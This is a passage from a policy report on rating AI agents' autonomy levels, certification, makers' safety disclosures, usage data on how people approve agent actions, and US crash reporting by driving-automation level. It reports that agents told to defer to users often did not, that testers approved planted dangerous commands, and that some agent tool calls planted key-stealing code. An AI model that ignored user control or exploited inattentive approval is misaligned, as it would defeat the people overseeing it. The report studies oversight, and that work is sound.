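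Assisted evaluation is more useful for assessing danger. Feng and colleagues point out that company safety frameworks often test whether an AI system can do something alone, such as earn revenue. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval, and only a test with a user present would show this. To measure autonomy, evaluators could keep the standby user but drop the threshold, and record where the agent stops and waits for an answer, whether or not it completes the task.

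### Logs of actual use

Logs of real work can provide that record. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score from two proportions. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent created itself while breaking down a larger goal. The consultation rate is the share of tasks for which it asked someone for information, advice or approval.

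Autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The two weights add up to 1. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 tasks in a week, creates 150 of them itself and consults the manager about 10. Its initiative rate is 0.75 and its consultation rate is 0.05, so with equal weights its score is 0.85. The score doesn't depend on how well the agent did the tasks, which avoids the main problem with assisted evaluation. But it also doesn't depend on whether the ten consultations were about the largest payments or trivial questions.

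Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a simulated beer supply chain, where agents ordered stock for a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. They divided 240 runs evenly among instructions for levels L1 ("The user should be in charge at all times") to L5. The scores still clustered near the top, ranging from 0.33 to 0.97 with a mean of 0.83. Telling a model to leave decisions to its user evidently doesn't ensure that it will. The simulated user approved every request, so the experiment can't show how agents react to a refusal.

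*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a different log-based measure, in which a model reads a condensed log and scores how independently an agent completed a job. The score falls when the user has to correct or redirect the agent, but not when the agent asks for information it needs. The score also depends partly on whether the agent finished the job, so capability affects this measure too.

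Hsu and colleagues use logs to check whether reviewers actually consider what they approve. Their scale for financial firms runs from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. A firm can claim T2 only if its logs show that reviewers spend time on proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers accept every proposal without considering it, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings.

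Logs are the best evidence of what an agent did, but the provider or deployer usually holds them, and they exist only after people have used the agent. A rule requiring registration before an agent goes on sale would have to use one of the other methods.

### Whether raters agree

A legal threshold would be unfair if two careful raters often put the same agent on different sides of it. No one appears to have published a test of how well independent raters agree when they assign agents to levels L1 to L5. For the index by Staufer and colleagues, a second person reviewed every entry, and the team discussed 37 discrepancies among 1,350 entries. They did not report agreement on autonomy levels separately.

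The closest test is by Cihon and colleagues, whose three raters assessed ten applications. Their overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools of their own that are hard to assess. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

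Three other studies asked raters to judge something related. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which one can read in much the same way:

- Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, sorted statements by Microsoft developers about how much autonomy they would give AI. The five levels depended on who decides and who acts. Alpha was 0.93.
- In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts judged how much human involvement various work tasks require. Alpha was 0.511.
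- In *DelegationBench* (2026), three people read 156 scenarios and judged what an agent should do. Alpha was 0.543 for whether it should simply act, and 0.437 when they also had to choose among asking and other alternatives.

When a text describes who decides, raters seem to agree on that more readily than on who *should* decide. This matters for L4, which depends on "consequential" actions. Two raters can probably agree that an agent stops before payments, but they may not agree on whether it should also stop before sending an email.

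### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party verify levels and issue autonomy certificates. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company. A certificate is a digital document that sets the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. It would accompany the agent's metadata so other developers and agents could read it.

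To obtain a certificate for an agent's autonomy level, the developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a given setting. An autonomy case must show that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. For an L3 certificate, the developer would have to show that the agent actually consults its user, not just that it can. The issuer then runs its own private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case.

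Certifying an agent's maximum level suits agents that can work at several levels. If a user asks an agent certified at L4 to check every step with them, nobody relying on the certificate is worse off. But if an agent certified at L3 stops consulting anyone, people who counted on those consultations lose a safeguard. A maximum is also harder to prove than a typical level, because one run above the limit refutes it, while runs within it only make it more plausible.

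A change to the agent's technical specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need approval. Renewal could be quicker for minor updates.

Even if autonomy is a design choice, voiding a certificate when the model changes makes sense for agents whose model determines when to ask, because a new model may ask less often. It makes less sense when software enforces the limit. A better model cannot pay a 600-euro invoice alone if the payment system blocks the transfer, so a quick check that the block still works should be enough. Hsu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for their profiles. Changes such as removing a critical control or replacing a model in a way that could alter tested behaviour void a profile,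 while others require only partial retesting or have no effect.

Feng and colleagues would issue certificates to developers. Hsu and colleagues instead attach each profile to one firm's deployment, because the same product can run with read-only access in a test environment or with full access in a live one. A developer might need an L5 certificate for a product with many settings, even if most customers use it at L3.

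### The levels of the four example agents

With their settings as described at the start, the four invented agents have these levels:

| Agent | Level | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Form agent | L4 | Plans and fills in the application alone, but cannot submit it without approval |
| Invoice agent | L4 | Pays small invoices alone, but needs a manager's approval for larger ones |
| Status monitor | L5 | Never waits for an answer; engineers can only read its log or switch it off |
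| Credit assistant | L1 | Works only when the loan officer calls it, and leaves the decision to the officer |

The status monitor is at L5 only because its engineers have no other controls. If they could give it new instructions while it ran, it would fit neither L4 nor L5.

### Hard cases and the choice of setting

These levels are less certain when users can change the settings. A rater can then base the level on the highest available setting, the default setting or the typical setting, which is the one used most of the time. The table applies all three to variations on the example agents.

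| Case | Highest available | Default | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form agent gains a mode in which it suggests one entry at a time and waits. It ships in that mode, but most users switch to unattended work | L4 | L1 | L4 |
| Users can switch off the form agent's approval step, after which it never stops for anything. Most leave it on | L5 | L4 | L4 |
| The company can remove the invoice agent's 500-euro limit but keeps it | L5 | L4 | L4, though 95% of invoices need no approval |
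| Either an officer or a lending agent can call the credit assistant. The officer is the default, but the lending agent handles most applications and decides on them alone | Assistant L1, whole chain L5 | L1 | Assistant L1, whole chain L5 |
| The form agent's user approves everything without reading it | L4 | L4 | L4 |

When an agent has several modes, the default is a misleading guide to its level because most users switch to another mode. A provider that wanted a low rating could ship its agent in a cautious mode and show every new user a button for a less cautious one. Defaults do influence behaviour, though. Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications they inspected kept AutoGen's default settings, so a rule that rewarded cautious defaults might help.

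Some agents have an approval step that users can switch off. Rating such an agent by its most autonomous setting puts it at L5, even if only one user in a thousand disables the step. But if the agent still stops to ask for a missing password with the step off, it remains at L4, because L4 covers agents that need their user only to get past an obstacle.

The invoice agent pays invoices up to a set limit without approval, and a manager approves any above it. The agent would be at L4 even if the limit were 5 million euros, so readers need to know the limit to tell how much it can spend without approval. "Typical" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to most of the invoices or most of the money. Suppose that out of 100 invoices, 95 average 100 euros and 5 average 10,000 euros, and only those 5 are above the limit. The agent pays 95% of the invoices without approval, but a manager approves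 84% of the money.

**An agent as the user.** The credit assistant's user is another agent, so the assistant's own level does not show that no person is involved. Liu and colleagues give a system of several agents the highest risk tier of any agent in it. That rule works for this chain because the lending agent is at L5. It would fail for a purchasing agent and a payment agent that approve each other's consequential actions. Each is at L4 because its user approves its actions, but that user is the other agent, and no human approves anything. It is safer to rate the whole chain by the role left to the nearest person.

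When a user approves everything, the agent's design is still L4 at every setting, but nobody exercises the control in practice. On the scale that Hsu and colleagues propose, reflexive approval can move an agent up a tier. However, a manager who never rejects a payment may be careless or may have a reliable agent. To find out which, Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals. If the manager caught only 2 of 20, the approvals would provide very little oversight. It would be harsh to change a provider's rating because of one inattentive customer. The deployer's rating is a fairer one to change, since the deployer decides how many approvals each employee must handle in a day.

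No single choice of setting works for both providers and deployers. A provider knows what its product can do but may not know how each customer has configured it, so it can reasonably report the highest available level and the default. A deployer knows which settings it has switched on, so it can report the highest level it permits. The typical level is closest to what third parties experience, but measuring it requires logs and it can change from month to month, so it suits periodic reports better than deciding whether a duty applies.

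## How autonomous deployed agents are, and what their makers disclose

Product documentation shows how much autonomy a provider offers, and usage data show how much of it people accept. The 2025 AI Agent Index is the fullest survey of documentation. Usage data are scarcer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings. The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic and mainly concern its coding agent, Claude Code.

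### What the AI Agent Index covers

Staufer and colleagues screened 95 products and kept 30. They filled in 45 fields for each, from the company's place of incorporation to the ways a user can stop the agent. The cutoff was 31 December 2025. They asked the companies for corrections, but only 23% responded, and four sent substantive comments.

To be included in the index, a product had to reach at least L2, be able to change things in its environment and handle general tasks. It also needed either a large public following or a prominent developer. None of the four invented agents would qualify, because the status monitor cannot change anything, the credit assistant is at L1, and the form agent and invoice agent each do only one job. The index therefore covers well-known general products and leaves out the specialised agents inside banks and public offices, which may matter more to a loan applicant.

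### Levels by type of agent

| Type | Agents | Examples | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, HubSpot Breeze | L1 to L2 while the customer designs an agent, L3 to L5 once it is deployed |

Chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini carry out one set of actions, then wait for the user's next prompt. Browser agents give users less chance to intervene. Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent offer no way to steer a task once it starts, though some other browser agents stop before logging in or paying.

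On an enterprise platform, a customer chooses what starts the agent, what it may do and where it must stop. The platform often has an AI assistant that helps with this design, and the L1 to L2 rating describes that assistant. The finished agent then runs whenever an email arrives or a database record changes. On six of the platforms, such agents can complete a task with no human involvement.

The ranges in the table are approximate. ChatGPT Agent is a chat product but spans L2 to L4, and a "deep research" mode can raise an ordinary chat assistant as high as L5. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, and Staufer and colleagues put those at L5. When HubSpot sells the platform, it can't know which kind of agent a customer will build.

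Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that run autonomously, including HubSpot's, have no documented way to do so. Probably either their documentation is incomplete or the customer has to withdraw the whole deployment to stop one agent. Otherwise, these agents would be more autonomous than L5, the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user still has an off switch.

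### What the makers disclose

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that the agent is AI | 21 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

Enterprise platforms generally leave it to the deployer to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and some deployers surely do, so the first figure does not mean that 21 agents pose as people. The cutoff also came seven months before the EU's notice duty took effect, and providers may have changed their defaults since.

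A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system's abilities and safety tests. Staufer and colleagues credit four agents with one (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). That count is generous, because elsewhere they describe only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for a model, Opus 4.5. The difference between a model's card and an agent's card matters because the same model can be safe in one agent and dangerous in another with different tools and fewer approval steps.

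Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks evaluated, internal test results, outside tests, benchmark results, programmes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The raters found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. An empty field doesn't prove neglect, since a company may test its agent without publishing the results, and an empty incident field may mean that nothing has gone wrong. But a website operator or a customer deciding whether to trust an agent can't tell these cases from neglect.

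### Whether more autonomous agents disclose less

The index's first published figures seemed to show that disclosure falls as autonomy rises, but a later revision changed the ranking of agent types. In the first figures, browser agents had both the highest autonomy and the highest share of missing safety information, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (February 2026).

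| Type | Empty safety fields, February | Empty safety fields, revised | Average per agent, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 43% | 42 of 96 (44%) | 3.5 of 8 |
| Browser | 64% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4.8 of 8 |
| Enterprise | 63% | 69 of 104 (66%) | 5.3 of 8 |

Enterprise platforms now have the most disclosure gaps, although browser agents still have the highest autonomy levels. Chat products still disclose the most, but their comparison with browser agents depends on only five of those agents. If the maker of one browser agent filled in five empty fields, the share of empty fields for browser agents would drop from 60% to 48%, close to that of chat products.

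Even if every field were independent evidence, a gap as large as the one between chat and browser agents would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The evidence is weaker than that because the fields are not independent: one good safety report fills several at once. The gap between chat and enterprise products is harder to attribute to chance, but it could exist because enterprise platform providers cannot publish test results for agents their customers have not yet designed.

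Safety disclosure seems to depend more on an agent's maker than on its type. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Among chat products, Claude Code has information in all eight safety fields and Manus in only one, a far larger difference than any between the types' averages.

By another measure, however, the more autonomous agents disclose more. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and reports that only four of them disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. The same four have system cards, while none of the other 17 agents in the index do. This is most likely because three large model developers made all four and already routinely published such cards.

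The index is good evidence that most makers disclose little about safety, but it only weakly supports the claim that makers of more autonomous agents disclose less. A lawmaker who wanted to impose a duty on the companies that disclose least therefore could not rely on an agent's autonomy to identify them.

### How long agents work between prompts

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, from when it starts until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

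The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that it came not only from better models but also from users coming to trust the product and giving it more ambitious tasks. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session on average to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. An agent that works for 40 minutes and then asks for approval is at L4, while one that finishes in ten seconds but has no way to ask for approval is at L5.

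Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt overall, but about five for users the model rated as novices at the task and about twelve for those it rated as experts.

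The study left out non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges prompts with the agent, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity. Autonomy is likely to be highest in such use, so these averages probably understate how independently Claude Code works overall.

Organisations that deploy agents in their own business appear more cautious. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of deployers typically let agents take at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

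### How users approve and interrupt

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before most actions unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

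Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anyone who completes 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have preferred to supervise the agent less from the start.

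*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of Claude Code sessions, partly supports these findings. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back with a correction after about 46% of prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code, but their corrections evidently missed some important problems. Those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent shared the writing.

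The two studies differ on how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that it asks more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The studies cover different users and may count stops differently, but a regulator who relied on only one of them would misjudge how often the agent consults people in other settings.

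Claude Code stops for reasons that correspond to more than one level of autonomy. In 35% of the stops in Anthropic's sample, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it clarified a vague request, which is how an L3 agent consults its user. In another 12% it asked for missing passwords or access, and in 11% it asked for approval, which is typical of L4.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about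 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, and people may take more care when a mistake would affect them. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers' lack of personal stake does not easily explain the decline within a session, since it was the same at the start. The decline fits a warning in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a considered preference.

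People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single permissions. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste, and a plan gives a person more to object to than a one-line command. But if the pattern holds in other products, two L4 agents can offer very different protection, depending on whether they ask the user to approve one plan or a hundred small steps.

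### Risk and autonomy of single actions

The 998,481 tool calls that Claude scored for Anthropic included financial trades and laboratory work, as well as server checks and patient records. The table gives average scores out of 10 for some of the most extreme groups.

| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
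| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A disclosure requirement that began at an autonomy score of 7 would cover the meeting reminders but not the medical records or the chemicals. It would also cover the hidden code, though Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests. Few groups combined high autonomy with high risk.

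Some scores look doubtful. For example, unsupervised cryptocurrency trading gets a risk score of only 2.2, although a bad trade can lose real money unless the trading is simulated.

In the whole sample, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. The share was 67% for highly complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

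The study covers only one provider's models. It also examines each call in isolation, so Anthropic can't see whether a person later reviewed the result in the customer's own software. An agent that drafts a hundred refunds overnight looks highly autonomous in such data even if a clerk checks every refund in the morning. Because the study samples calls rather than deployments, agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, count for more than agents that make only two or three.

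### Agents outside coding

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Software tools also made up 67% of the 177,436 publicly available agent tools that Stein studied, and 90% of downloads. Coding is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal memo can take as much expertise as writing it. The way programmers supervise agents may therefore be a poor guide to how people supervise them in other settings, such as a benefits office.

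Other uses are growing. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, has more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% of them are knowledge workers rather than developers, and this group is growing more than three times as fast as the developers. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that among active users of OpenAI's products at outside organisations, the share using Codex rose from almost nothing in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026.

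Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 of Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Business operations such as reconciling spreadsheets made up 33.4% of sessions, and software development made up 8.7%. Neither company reported how often users of these office agents approve or interrupt anything. The levels of autonomy at which people use agents outside coding remain largely unknown.

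There is better evidence that agents can do more. Stein found that tools that make changes, such as editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, and the increase is in agency, not necessarily in autonomy.

### What happens to a level after release

If a law had required Anthropic to register Claude Code's autonomy level once, when it went on sale in 2025, how accurate the entry remained would have depended on which setting the law asked for.

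A level based on the default settings would have become outdated on 14 August 2026, when new sessions on most individual and team plans began in "auto mode". In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. Claude still asks the user when it cannot find a way past a block, so the default is now close to L4. Customers who had never changed their settings got a more autonomous agent under the same product name. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the mode to most of its other Claude apps.

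An entry giving only the typical level of autonomy would have left out many sessions from the start. Even experienced users manually approved at least some actions in most of their sessions, so "manual approval" would have been correct, but roughly two in five of their sessions ran without it. By June 2026, a quarter of all interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off.

An entry for the highest available level would have stayed accurate longest, because users could switch off approvals well before auto mode became the default. But it too can become outdated when a provider adds a feature. In July 2026, Cowork gained the ability to run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so a job can now start with nobody there to answer a question. An entry for the highest level is also the least informative, because it would be the same for a programmer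 who approves every command and for one who has switched the prompts off.

Anthropic describes autonomy as emerging from the model, the user and the product together, and it advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action. The company would benefit commercially if lawmakers followed that advice, though its data on inattentive approval support it. A duty to report an agent's autonomy level is a different kind of requirement, and it could accommodate changes to the product if the provider updated its entry whenever it changed a default or added a way for the agent to run unattended.

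An autonomy level assigned at release would be reliable only if neither users nor later updates could change the approval step. If the form agent could never submit an application without its user's consent, and its provider had to file a new entry before removing that limit, the original entry would stay correct no matter how much users came to trust the agent.

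## Crash reporting by level of driving automation

US road-safety rules already tie a reporting duty to the level of automation. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation, and it requires more reports at higher SAE levels. The duty applies only after a crash, whatever the vehicle's level.

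### Who must report, and when

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets the current crash reporting rules. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names on a list and serves with the order, not to private drivers. The listed companies make vehicles or equipment with SAE Level 2 driver assistance or an automated driving system (SAE Levels 3 to 5), or operate vehicles with an automated driving system. In May 2026 the list had 106 names.

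A crash counts if it happens on a publicly accessible road and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. If an SAE Level 2 system hands control back to the driver ten seconds before the car hits a barrier and the air bags go off, the manufacturer must still report the crash, even though the driver was steering at impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the window allows for the time a handover takes and for driver confusion about who is in control.

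What the company must report, and how soon, depends on the level and the damage:

| Outcome of the crash | SAE Level 2 | SAE Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only other property damage, above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
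| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

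The order takes its definitions from the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a later revision of the standard cannot change who must report. It divides the six SAE levels into only three groups. SAE Levels 0 and 1 carry no reporting duty, SAE Level 2 carries a limited one, and SAE Levels 3 to 5 share the strictest. Classifying a car as SAE Level 3 rather than Level 4 therefore does not change its reporting deadlines.

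NHTSA requires more crash reporting for automated driving systems because they perform the whole driving task without a driver's involvement. A prototype counts as an automated driving system if its maker intends it to become one, so having a safety operator on board doesn't lower its level.

### From the first order to the 2026 renewal

Until the third amendment took effect in June 2025, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and collisions with vulnerable road users, and had to send an update within ten days. They had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, and file a monthly report even when they had no crashes. The amendment also dropped tow-aways as a reason to report an SAE Level 2 crash.

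NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains the change from a one-day deadline to a five-day one. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA often didn't follow up until several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the new rules, down from 31,319.

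The order runs until April 2028, but US law also requires the Office of Management and Budget to approve such data collections. Companies don't have to respond to a collection that lacks a valid approval number. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a current approval (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). By May it was asking to reinstate a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person, and left the order unchanged.

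NHTSA has been slow to propose a permanent rule. While an earlier version of the order was in force, the agency announced that it would propose one that November, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. As of its May 2026 notice, it was still planning the proposal. The law firm Sidley expects the rule to largely copy the order, possibly with a wider scope.

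### Misreported levels and missing data

NHTSA acknowledges on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that under earlier versions of the order some companies misclassified SAE Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. The agency is working with them to correct the records, but it doesn't say how many entries were wrong or why. One likely source of confusion is that the charts previously sorted crashes by the equipment on the vehicle, whereas they now sort them by the system that was engaged. Some reports don't identify the engaged system, and NHTSA publishes those in a separate file.

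These errors matter because the companies had unusually good conditions for getting levels right. They specialise in vehicles, they share one published standard, and the order required them only to distinguish SAE Level 2 from the levels above it. Agent providers would have to use a much less settled scale.

The reports also can't show which system is safer, because companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company drives 10 million miles and reports 50 crashes, while another drives 1 million miles and reports 10. The first company has half the crash rate, 5 per million miles compared with 10, but the published counts would show only that it had five times as many crashes.

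Crash report counts are also a poor way to compare levels of automation. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on SAE Level 2 systems, although Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and automated driving systems are still rare. Monthly reports of minor damage, which are required only for automated driving systems, account for 2,615 of the 5,425.

To compare SAE Level 4 vehicles fairly with human drivers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) had to exclude most of the records it examined. It discarded 25% of the unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes as milder than those people usually report to the police, which left about one record in six. The institute wants companies to report miles driven every month. It also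 wants the reporting form to record the exact SAE level, because the current form groups Levels 3 to 5 together.

NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reporting requirements. It regards the order as an early warning of possible defects rather than a scorecard, and it can request mileage or the exact level when it investigates. That is a reasonable defence of the order's purpose, but lawmakers cannot tell from five years of reports whether higher levels of automation are more dangerous, which is what they would most like to know before setting a threshold by level.

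The most serious gap is in what companies know about crashes. Automated driving systems usually have many sensors and send detailed data to their operators. Most SAE Level 2 cars are privately owned and many record little data, so the maker may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA therefore warns that a company with good telemetry (data the car transmits to its maker) may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them.

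Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, an SAE Level 2 system, show that a manufacturer can take weeks to learn of a crash. According to federal investigators' findings cited in Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

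A reporting duty that starts with notice gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Consumer Reports proposed that a maker technically able to receive data or monitor its vehicles should have a duty to find incidents and report them. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and replied that it already covers information from any source. That reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company that receives no information still has nothing to report.

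### Tesla and the California rules

California's reporting requirements for companies testing automated vehicles all started at one level, SAE Level 3. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles, which its regulations define as SAE Levels 3 to 5. Companies with a testing permit had to report collisions within ten days and file a yearly report of disengagements, the occasions when the system gave up control or the test driver took over. Companies testing SAE Level 2 systems did not have to file either report.

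In letters to the DMV in November and December 2020, Tesla classified its City Streets feature as SAE Level 2. The feature steers through junctions and town traffic, and Tesla sold it as part of an option called Full Self-Driving. Tesla listed things the system could not reliably recognise or respond to, such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, so the driver remained responsible for watching the road. Tesla said it expected the final release to stay at Level 2.

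The DMV at first accepted that its autonomous vehicle rules did not apply. In January 2022 it wrote to State Senator Lena Gonzalez that it was reconsidering, and mentioned software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. Meanwhile, customers used the feature on public roads, and Tesla filed no disengagement reports about it.

The classification is hard to call false, because J3016 puts a system at SAE Level 2 if the driver has to supervise it constantly, and Tesla required that. But the feature's name and Tesla's ambitions for it resembled those of systems whose makers had to report, and the public got no comparable data on it. Because the level depends on the role the maker assigns to the driver, the maker has considerable influence over its own reporting duties.

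The same classification had much less effect under the federal order. Because NHTSA's order covers SAE Level 2, Tesla has had to report severe crashes in California as everywhere else, but it avoids reporting minor ones. Graded thresholds make a favourable classification less valuable, because moving down one level removes only part of the duty.

A California law in force since 2023 imposes different duties for SAE Level 2 features. It bars makers and dealers from naming a feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. They must also give buyers a separate notice describing what the feature does and its limits, and must do the same when a software update adds a feature. The person who must supervise an SAE Level 2 system needs this information more than a passenger does at SAE Level 4.

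In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the yearly disengagement reports for autonomous vehicles with more specific data, including system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. Disengagements were a poor measure because cautious test drivers made a system look worse by taking over more often. The proposal kept the boundary at SAE Level 3, so the new reporting requirements still would not have covered Tesla's system, which was classified as Level 2.

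### The dispute over SAE Level 2

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' main trade group, wants SAE Level 2 removed from the federal order. It points out in its comment that Level 2 features were in more than a quarter of new vehicles in model year 2021 and were available in roughly half by model year 2025. It argues that a rule covering most new cars should go through full rulemaking. It also sees no need for reports on systems that require the driver to stay attentive and in control.

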